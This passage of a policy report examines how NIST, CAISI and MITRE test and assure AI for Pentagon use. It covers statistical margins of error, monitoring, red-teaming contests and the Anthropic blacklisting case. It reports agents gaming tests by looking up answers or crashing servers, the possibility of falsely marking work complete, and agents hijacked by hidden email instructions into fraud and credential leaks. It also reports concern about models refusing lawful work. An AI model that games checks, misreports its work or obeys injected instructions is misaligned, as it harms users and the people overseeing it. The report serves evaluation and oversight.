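where B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W measures its inconsistency on a single question. Repetition shrinks only W/k.

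Suppose the model always answers 300 of the questions correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 200 correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10.

| Answers per question | Margin for these 500 questions | Margin for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 points |

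By repeating the questions enough times, testers can learn the model's accuracy on those 500 questions almost exactly. For the wider population of questions, the margin never falls below 2.1 points, because they have only 500 questions. If the model were always right on 400 questions and always wrong on the other 100, repetition would not help and the margin would stay at 3.5 points. Halving it would require 1,500 more questions.

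Evaluators who confuse benchmark accuracy with generalised accuracy can rank models wrongly. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found pairs whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalised accuracy does not. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 difficult science questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points when a model answers each question once. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring of two models might be choosing one that did better only because of which questions the benchmark included.

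AI 800-3 also recommends considering a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which statisticians use widely but AI evaluators seldom do. In a simple version, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 would have about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.6, and a 50% chance with a difficulty of 2. Fitting the equation to many models at once lets evaluators estimate how hard each question is and usually gives a narrower margin of error from the same data.

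The method requires more assumptions. Evaluators typically assume that question difficulty follows a bell curve. If a benchmark consisted of very easy questions and nearly impossible ones, with little in between, the narrower margin could be wrong. NIST acknowledges that the method relies on assumptions and points out that it provides some ways to check them.

On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates were surprisingly only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. The writers may have labelled their questions badly, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. If the second explanation is right, DARPA's ASIMOV programme could have the same problem with its difficulty ratings, since a scene that an experienced officer finds difficult may not be difficult for the system.

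The method also separates the two kinds of failure that the Princeton comment described. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Each model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but was more likely to get a fallacy question right on one run and wrong on the next. NIST published AI 800-3 as a finished report, apparently without a formal comment round, so it has attracted less public criticism than AI 800-2.

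### AI 800-4 on monitoring after deployment

Even a well-measured accuracy applies only to the population that the test questions represent. NIST's AI 800-4, published on 6 March 2026, covers the challenges of monitoring systems already in use. NIST argues that the need for monitoring grows as more companies and government bodies adopt AI. The report does not set a standard that a system can pass or fail.

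One challenge is that a deployed system has no answer key. A benchmark program can immediately flag a wrong torque for a bolt, but in a workshop nobody may find out until the bolt fails. The Army would need experts to check a sample of answers. Suppose the model's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. To have about an 80% chance of noticing, while raising a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, the experts would have to check around 900 answers. A busy depot could do that in a few weeks, but a unit in combat, where the error rate is most likely to change, probably could not.

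Manual 5000.101 requires drift monitoring, some of which does not need known correct answers. Automatic checks can detect changes in the incoming questions or images, but they cannot show whether the answers have become worse.

### The draft testing standard

NIST is also trying to speed up the writing of formal standards, which usually takes years of negotiation. In its "zero drafts" pilot, it writes a first draft, collects comments and then passes the draft to the private organisations that issue standards. One of the pilot's first two subjects is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

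Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended purpose. The repair assistant might pass verification by answering 96% of test questions correctly, but it would fail validation if mechanics misunderstood its correct answers and assembled the brakes wrongly.

By March 2026, NIST had released an outline of the TEVV standard for comment and planned to publish a full draft. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) praised NIST for avoiding fixed methods in a field that changes quickly. The company, which hosts openly available AI models, objected that the proposal treated all evaluation as TEVV, although people also use benchmarks to compare models and stress tests to look for dangerous behaviour. A certifier might instead object to the lack of fixed methods, because if each organisation chooses its own, two systems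 could both comply with the standard after tests of very different difficulty.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft numbered AI 200-2 and released in August 2026, describes a four-stage method for designing tests. An organisation decides what it wants to know, then assembles "events" and "tools" that produce data on each quality of interest. For the repair assistant, the events might include a benchmark, an attempt to provoke dangerous advice and a trial in a workshop. Unlike AI 800-2, the method is meant for nearly any kind of AI, so an Army programme could also use it to plan tests of a camera system. The comment period ended on 6 October.

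The draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights concluded that organisations should ask whether the tests gave them the information they needed about the system in its intended use, rather than aim to show that it has "passed TEVV". This is good advice for a company choosing software, but it is less helpful to a military official who must either sign an approval or refuse, and who needs some threshold for that decision even if developers will aim for it.

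### ARIA

NIST has also run its own evaluations, including Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which covers what happens when people use an AI application as well as what the model can do. The aim is to assess what NIST calls "contextual robustness", the ability to keep working across a variety of real settings and meet users' expectations there.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, all based on language models. NIST tested them in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to adapt advice to different people's diets, and in Pathfinder, it had to give factual information about places and travel. TV Spoilers is a harmless substitute for more serious tasks in which a model has to use confidential information without revealing it.

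Each application went through three levels of testing. Model testing used prepared prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it more or less normally. Experts then annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results in a "measurement tree", in which detailed scores feed into broader ones. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that evaluators can start from the overall result and examine its parts.

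An overall score can hide a serious weakness. If an application scored 9 out of 10 in model testing, 9 in field testing and 3 in red teaming, its simple average would be a respectable 7. An official who looked only at the score at the top of the tree might approve an application that is easy to trick.

In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) concluded that the three levels of testing can supply both expert judgements and users' impressions, and that the trees combine them transparently. This conclusion is about the method, and a pilot of seven applications can tell a buyer little about how reliable AI applications are. According to the *ARIA Program Overview*, NIST had planned the first full evaluation for spring 2025, but its report of November 2025 still covers only the pilot. NIST did not design ARIA for operational or certification testing, according to the overview.

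### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's newest programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), keeps its test data secret so that models cannot memorise the answers in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* contrasts AITE with public leaderboards, which usually lack this protection.

NIST (2026) published the programme's road map on 24 July 2026. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data, scores them and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The programme is supposed to grow in four phases from three tests to hundreds, though the road map gives no dates for the phases.

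The first three tests concern quantum dots, variants in the human genome and events in public safety videos, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. At launch, only one model had results. NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls it "Example Model 1", so the model's main purpose was probably to show that the system works.

In the quantum dot test, the model takes a small part of an electrical measurement and gives the probability that it shows one dot, two dots or none. Quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and some quantum computers use them. The example model had a mean squared error of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30. A buyer needs a baseline as much as this interval, because the interval does not show whether 0.27 is good. One baseline is a model that always gives each category a probability of one third. If every image clearly belonged to one category, this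 baseline would have an error of 0.22 when averaged over the three probabilities, which is better than the example model's. If the three errors are added instead, the baseline would have an error of 0.67, and the example model would look fairly capable.

Secret test data also loses some of its value when developers can submit many versions of a model. Suppose a company submits 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a hidden test of 500 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score about 84.5% by luck alone. The Army would face the same problem if it let a contractor test models repeatedly on the independent test set that Manual 5000.101 requires.

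### What carries over to defence

NIST's influence on the Pentagon is clearest in cybersecurity. The Pentagon takes most of its security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and commonly requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to protect it according to another NIST publication, SP 800-171. It could write AI 800-2 or AI 800-3 into contracts in the same way, for example by requiring bidders to report generalised accuracy with its margin of error.

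In January 2026, NIST published a draft outline of "overlays", which adapt the cybersecurity controls in SP 800-53 to AI systems. If the Pentagon adopts them, authorising officials will be able to check for threats specific to AI, but still not for accuracy.

The Pentagon has drawn on the risk management framework more loosely. In 2023 the department's AI office published a Responsible AI Toolkit, based partly on NIST's framework, with questions for programme teams about a system's purpose, risks and testing. Like the framework, the toolkit was voluntary, and it is unclear how many programmes still use it under Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026.

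AI 800-3 may be the most useful to military testers, although NIST illustrated it with language models. Suppose the Army tests its ground vehicle's cameras at ten sites, with 1,000 encounters at each, and the cameras detect 90% of the people they should. The sites are like benchmark questions, and further encounters at one site are like repeated answers to one question. If the detection rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the margin of error for sites in general is about 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 points if all 10,000 encounters are wrongly treated as independent. More driving at the same ten sites will hardly reduce the 3.6-point margin, but spreading the same number of encounters over 100 sites would reduce it to about 1.2 points.

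Other parts of NIST's approach transfer less well to defence systems. In most benchmarks, one answer does not affect the next question, but a vehicle that misjudges one bend arrives at the next in the wrong position. Testers therefore have to score whole journeys, and they can run far fewer journeys than benchmark questions. None of ARIA's applications moved anything in the physical world. AITE's video test is closer to military perception, and NIST intends the platform to hold sensitive unclassified data eventually, but that plan would not cover classified images.

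Generalised accuracy also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of those the system will face in use, which is not true if an enemy chooses the inputs. NIST covers deliberate attacks separately in AI 100-2. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on AI agents.

Failures that are both rare and catastrophic are the hardest to measure this way. In an accuracy score, a wrong part number and an instruction to release the brakes on a slope each count as one error. Testers could count the dangerous answers separately, as the Princeton comment in effect recommends. But by the 3/n rule, a model that gave no dangerous answers to 500 test questions could still give up to six a day if it answers 1,000 questions daily.

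## Does the government test the frontier models that the military buys?

Federal testers have examined dozens of AI models, including some from companies that supply the Pentagon. They mainly test whether a model could help someone hack a computer or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether an attacker could turn it against its user. It is much harder to find out whether anyone measures, before these models reach the Pentagon's networks, how reliably they do military work.

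### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the NIST centre that tests frontier models, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release.

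By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Testers want this because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might later unlock. NIST explained in March that some companies also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safety rules.

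The May agreements allow testing in classified environments. But CAISSI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Other agencies presumably lead most of the classified work.

The centre is small for this task. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

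The public sees little of the testing. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause while officials put a new executive order into effect. Publication does not seem to have stopped completely, although ABC News reported in November that it had. NIST lists assessments of three models released since June, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but all three are Chinese and the Pentagon buys American models.

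### The TRAINS taskforce

The Pentagon may see more than the public does. In November 2024, CAISSI's predecessor set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which CAISSI now chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members:

- the Pentagon, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- ten national laboratories and the Energy Department, which owns them;
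- Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS. They develop tests together, run joint red-team exercises and assess national security risks. Each contributes expertise that a small centre could not easily hire, such as knowledge of nuclear materials. TRAINS also aims to pass its findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

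The taskforce's subjects include "conventional military capabilities" as well as cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological risks. Its stated purpose is to manage emerging risks and stop adversaries from misusing American technology, so its tests would more likely check whether a model could help an enemy plan an attack than whether it plans a supply convoy well, though the phrase could cover both.

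### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, a larger role. The order told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST has a consulting role, through the secretary of commerce.

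The programme is voluntary, and the order forbids using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks. In August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

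The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so it is a poor guide to which models the military most needs to check. A model that is bad at hacking would fall below it, even if intelligence officers relied on its summaries of reports and those summaries regularly included enemy units that didn't exist.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, including one run by MITRE, assess the models and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government sponsors, including the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. An extra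 assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

### What the published tests found

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The largest differences were in security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

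One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another test covered agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email attachment. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

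The American models did better but were not secure, since at 8% they would answer two of every 25 malicious requests on average. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, so an organisation that offers its staff several models cannot assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the others.

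The tests have since become more demanding. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. To imitate an attacker who rehearses first, they tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice data, chose the best one for each model and situation, and measured how often it worked on fresh data. None of the known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used software that keeps improving its attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models tested, but not for as long as the American models.

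The same assessment shows how much a comparison between models depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best of three American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known software flaw into a working attack | 21.4% | 57.2% |

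A buyer who saw only the science scores would think the models were nearly equal, but the best American model scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Because the gap between models can vary this much from test to test, none of these scores can replace a test on the military task.

Models can also get a good score without doing the task. NIST searched the records of its earlier tests for agents that had cheated, meaning they had exploited a gap between what a test was supposed to measure and how it worked in practice. Some agents looked up the answers online. Others, told to break into a server through a particular flaw, flooded it with traffic until it crashed. In one internal cyber benchmark, 4.8% of all runs succeeded by cheating, compared with about 0.3% in two public benchmarks. These are lower limits, because the search may have missed some cases. If a model scored 30% on the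 internal benchmark and cheated at that rate, its real success rate would be about 25%.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also reported cheating by frontier models in its tests. Cheating matters outside tests too. An agent that the Army told to clear a backlog of repair requests might mark them all as complete without the vehicles being repaired. The depot's figures would look excellent, and staff might not discover the problem until they tried to drive the vehicles.

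Government testing can improve products. OpenAI said its work with NIST helped find two new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were useless to an attacker, but a skilled attacker could have combined them with a known hijacking technique to control the computer systems an agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites.

### Dangerous capabilities and reliable performance

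A test for dangerous capabilities measures the most a model can do, while a buyer needs to know what it will do nearly every time. A model that succeeds at a task on 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding all ten times. The 97% figure is alarming if the task is breaking into a power station, but a model this unreliable is useless for calculating how much ammunition a battalion needs.

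For the capability scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, testers switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure "maximal capabilities". For PortBench, they reported the maximum share of hidden tests that a model's program passed. These choices are sensible for finding out how dangerous a model might be, but a soldier would use a version with its safeguards on and would often ask only once.

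The same score can be too high for one purpose and too low for another. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISSI, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A security official might worry that a novice could get that much help, while an Army chemist with a legitimate question would worry about the roughly 33% that the model did not answer correctly.

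The two kinds of test overlap. A model that an enemy can hijack through an email is unreliable for any task that involves reading email, so the Pentagon should care about the hijacking results. Scores in mathematics and software engineering also show roughly which models are stronger. But a model could resist every known attack, refuse every question about nerve agents and still give a mechanic the wrong torque for a wheel bolt.

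### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website through which it planned to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon expected ChatGPT to help with unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

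The only approval Vincent describes is Impact Level 5, which covers systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Like the authorisation to operate that the Army's ground vehicle needs, it concerns data security and does not show that the system's answers are right. The Pentagon may also test the models on military tasks without announcing it. If so, its testers have to work out much of the method themselves, because the detailed procedures in Manual 5000.101 exclude generative AI.

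Light testing may be enough for much of this work, since a clerk who gets a badly worded travel form can correct it. But even a small error rate matters when millions of people use a system. If 3 million people each asked one question a week and 2% of the answers were wrong, there would be 60,000 wrong answers a week. Most would do no harm, but finding the ones that did would require checking what people used them for.

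Mistakes on the classified networks could be more serious. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI there "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) mentions the companies' models alongside research suggesting that AI systems acting as military decision-makers tend to favour rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes when time is short. Before a headquarters used a model to compare courses of action, testers would need to check it for this tendency, which a jailbreak test would not reveal.

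At least three of the eight companies (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) have worked with CAISSI under testing agreements. The government could use these agreements to ask for tests of military tasks. It has begun similar work for civilian agencies. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, CAISSI will help evaluate models at the buying stage for a federal AI platform called USAi. A Pentagon version would need classified test questions and many more military experts to mark the answers, and $10 million a year would pay for little of this.

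### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

A 2026 lawsuit was partly about whether frontier models are reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account.

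Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. Hegseth argues that the company's restrictions could themselves endanger military operations. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his decision to blacklist the company by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

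Both arguments are about reliability, but Anthropic fears that a weapon would act when it should not, while the Pentagon fears that a model would stop when it should act. Neither statement includes a failure rate. Testers could measure wrongful refusals fairly easily by giving a model 1,000 lawful requests from past exercises and counting how many it refuses. CAISSI already does something close to this for a different purpose. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it recorded how many messages each model completed on hacking tasks before refusing to continue, up to a limit of 300. Measuring how often a weapon acts when it should not is much harder, because testers would need realistic combat scenarios and agreement on when the weapon should have held its fire.

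A model can also carry out tasks that its supplier's contract forbids, or refuse tasks that the contract allows. The Pentagon would therefore need to test every supplier's models for unexpected refusals, including models from suppliers that accepted "any lawful use". An autonomous weapon that used one of these models would normally need senior review under Directive 3000.09, whatever the contract said.

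The courts have not settled the dispute. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In October, the company asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the September ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). No decision on that request seems to be public. The judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, which does not require them to determine how often Claude would fail in a weapon.

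### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act to help the Pentagon learn more about the models it already uses. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

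According to Vincent, the companies would have to describe their security measures and say who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to report suspected security incidents, theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or taken actions that nobody had asked for. Companies would have to tell the Pentagon about serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and about significant vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising their importance. Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

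The bill was still a proposal on 8 October, when Vincent reported on it. Its sponsors stress different dangers. Banks wants to stop insiders and foreign spies from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails.

The reports on model behaviour would be the most useful for judging reliability, because some failures appear only after many people have used a model. But like the incident reports that MITRE collects, they would not give a failure rate. Suppose one company reports three cases in which its model took an unrequested action, and another reports 30. The second model may be worse, it may have handled a hundred times as many tasks, or its maker may have searched harder for failures. To find out which, the Pentagon would need to know how many tasks each model had attempted and how each company had searched.

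## How does MITRE turn assurance into an engineering process?

Testers, safety engineers and security assessors each supply part of the evidence about a military AI system. Someone still has to decide what evidence to collect, notice what is missing and judge whether the evidence as a whole justifies using the system. MITRE, which advises many of the agencies that face this problem, has published a step-by-step process for doing this.

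In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) define assurance as a process of finding, assessing and managing a system's risks throughout its life, so that it works effectively and benefits its stakeholders. Most engineers use the word for the confidence that such a process should produce. The difference matters because a team can complete every step and still have good reason to doubt the system. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that, even then, some stakeholders may find the remaining risk too high.

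MITRE's definition of assurance also covers more than safety. Its process counts ineffectiveness as a risk, so a camera system that never hurts anyone but rarely finds a target would fail it, even though the system could pass a safety analysis.

### Four steps and a plan

| Step | What the team does | What it adds to the assurance plan |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | Studies the mission, the system, its users and foreseeable misuse | Responsibilities and schedule, description of the system, testable requirements |
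| Characterise and prioritise risks | Estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, mainly from expert judgement and early tests | A first risk assessment |
| Evaluate risks | Tests the parts, the whole system, and the system with its users in realistic conditions | Measurements that complete the risk assessment |
| Manage risks | Removes, reduces, shares or avoids each risk, then evaluates the system again | Rules for the rest of the system's life, and a record of the remaining risk |

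The team repeats the steps until the system reaches the level of assurance its owners want. Early evaluations can be as simple as showing users a paper prototype. A team can stop after any step and still have something useful, such as a list of its main concerns.

The results go into an AI Assurance Plan, which has 13 parts. Four cover management, including who does each task and who approves it. Three describe the system's purpose, requirements and risks. The other six are protocols for record keeping, version control, changes, reported problems, monitoring, and verification and validation.

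For the Army's ground vehicle, the protocol on changes would state which tests must follow each retraining. This could help the officials who have to judge whether retraining has changed a weapon enough to need a new senior review. The protocol on monitoring would specify who looks for drift and what they must do when they find it.

Robbins and colleagues want every requirement to be testable, and the harm and likelihood of each risk to be testable too. This is reasonable for frequent failures, such as a camera missing one person in 100. But the rarest risks, which may also be the worst, would take too many test hours to measure, so teams will have to rely on judgement for those.

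### The Risk Discovery Protocol

MITRE carries out the first step through a structured interview. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance*, provide the script. The interviewee is whoever brought the system to MITRE, which would often be its developer or sponsor. The interview has four phases, ideally spread over three sessions:

- **Understand.** Interviewers ask what problem the system addresses, how it works, where people are involved and what should happen if everything goes right.
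- **Identify.** They ask what worries the interviewee most, and why. They record whether each worry comes from direct observation, research, policy, a superior's order or just tradition.
- **Discover.** They go through 11 categories of need, including effectiveness, security, safety and privacy, to prompt concerns that the interviewee has not mentioned.
- **Prioritise.** The interviewee narrows the list to about six needs and describes the worst credible result of neglecting each one. They then rate its severity and likelihood, and say how much risk would be acceptable.

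The categories come from MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2024), which organisations are meant to use alongside their own frameworks. Interviewers can also present up to three similar past systems, although the collection of past cases was still a plan in October 2024.

The interview produces a Priority Report with a summary of the system, its assurance needs, the worst credible impacts, the ratings and MITRE's recommendations. Interviewers ask about the risk at the current stage of development and the risk the interviewee expects after deployment.

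Recording the reasons behind concerns is useful because a concern based on an observed failure deserves more weight than one based on habit. But the interviewee has to guess what end users would worry about. A contractor may not know, for example, that soldiers switch off an alarm because it sounds too often. MITRE's wider process does bring in users later, during evaluation.

The likelihood ratings are a more serious problem. The interviewee chooses between a scale based on failures per year and one based on failures per use, and the two can give very different ratings. Suppose a target-recognition aid examines 50,000 vehicles a year, each counting as one use, and makes a dangerous mistake once in every 2,000. That likelihood is "very low" on the per-use scale, because it is rarer than once in 1,000 uses. But the aid makes 25 such mistakes a year, which is "high" on the yearly scale. If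 the impact is severe, the NIST matrix that the protocol uses turns the first rating into a low risk and the second into a high one. MITRE could fix this by requiring the yearly scale for any system that people use often.

### The laboratory and its pilots

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, on 25 March 2024 (MITRE, 2024). According to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, the lab has physical and digital test facilities and accepts systems at any stage, from an idea to a product already in use. Its tools include a searchable collection of metrics and test methods, a protected environment for testing applications built on language models, and software that records how people respond to an interactive AI system. FedScoop reported that Charles Clancy, MITRE's technology chief, said at the opening that the lab would pilot ideas that different sectors could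 then adapt.

Robbins and colleagues tried the process on five systems: a tool for searching policies, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope that overlays AI results on the image, a biometric system and a hospital robot. They describe only the robot in detail, although the course-of-action program sounds the most relevant to a military headquarters.

The robot finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the patient's medical record. In its first analysis, the team identified two especially worrying hazards. The robot could mistake one patient for another, which might lead to the wrong treatment. It could also get lost, which was fairly likely and would waste time. The team redesigned the software so that the robot could misidentify a patient only if several unlikely, independent failures occurred. It also added a separate positioning system,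 similar to an indoor GPS, to check the robot's location.

The team then repeated the process on the improved robot and found 58 relevant risks. After tests on stored data, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants, the team concluded that it had adequately controlled the risks. It published no failure rates, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion. The study also had no comparison team using an ordinary hazard analysis, which might have found the same two hazards.

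The pilot team wrote protocols for the later part of the process, which covers changes and monitoring, but didn't put them into practice. Those protocols would matter most for a military system whose surroundings and opponents keep changing. The robot's second positioning system also has no dependable equivalent in war, because an enemy can jam GPS.

In another pilot, the designers had not collected and used enough specialist knowledge about the task, which made the system's outputs less valid. Better metrics might not have caught this problem. Robbins and colleagues concluded that some assurance concerns are unlikely to match any metric or method in their collection.

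### SAFE-AI and recent work with NIST

MITRE has developed security guidance in more detail than the rest of the process. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) explain how to add AI threats to the security controls that federal agencies already take from NIST's catalogue. They wrote the guidance because NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI.

SAFE-AI divides a system into its environment (such as networks and storage), software platform, models and data. It takes threats largely from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and lists the relevant controls for each of these four elements. For the threat that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model, for example, the controls on the environment include limiting each user's access and removing unneeded functions. SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. It deliberately leaves out reliability, fairness and explainability.

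SAFE-AI changes three steps of the usual security process. During preparation, organisations bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much risk they will tolerate. They then use the list of threats to select controls, and during assessment their assessors ask extra questions about each element. Assessors can otherwise keep their existing procedures, so a Pentagon authorising official could adopt SAFE-AI without waiting for a new approval system.

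SAFE-AI also describes the risk that remains after an organisation applies the controls. For example, it recommends checking data against a trusted baseline to detect poisoning, but warns that the baseline may be incomplete or unlike the data in use. It also warns that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly. On a classified network, a model that the Army trained further on secret reports would therefore need the same protection as the reports.

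SAFE-AI will probably matter less once NIST finishes its own overlays for AI. In its January draft, NIST (2026) assumes that organisations have already applied its controls for moderate-impact systems, and asks reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to assume are in place.

MITRE's newest projects with NIST focus more on adoption than on assurance. In August 2026, NIST announced that one of the two AI centres it runs with MITRE had started a project to produce civilian and military drones. The project aims to use AI to increase production capacity tenfold in two years. The other centre is developing AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and repair the damage. NIST also expects the centres to develop methods for evaluating the technology, but the drone project's production target does not measure how often the drones' software fails.

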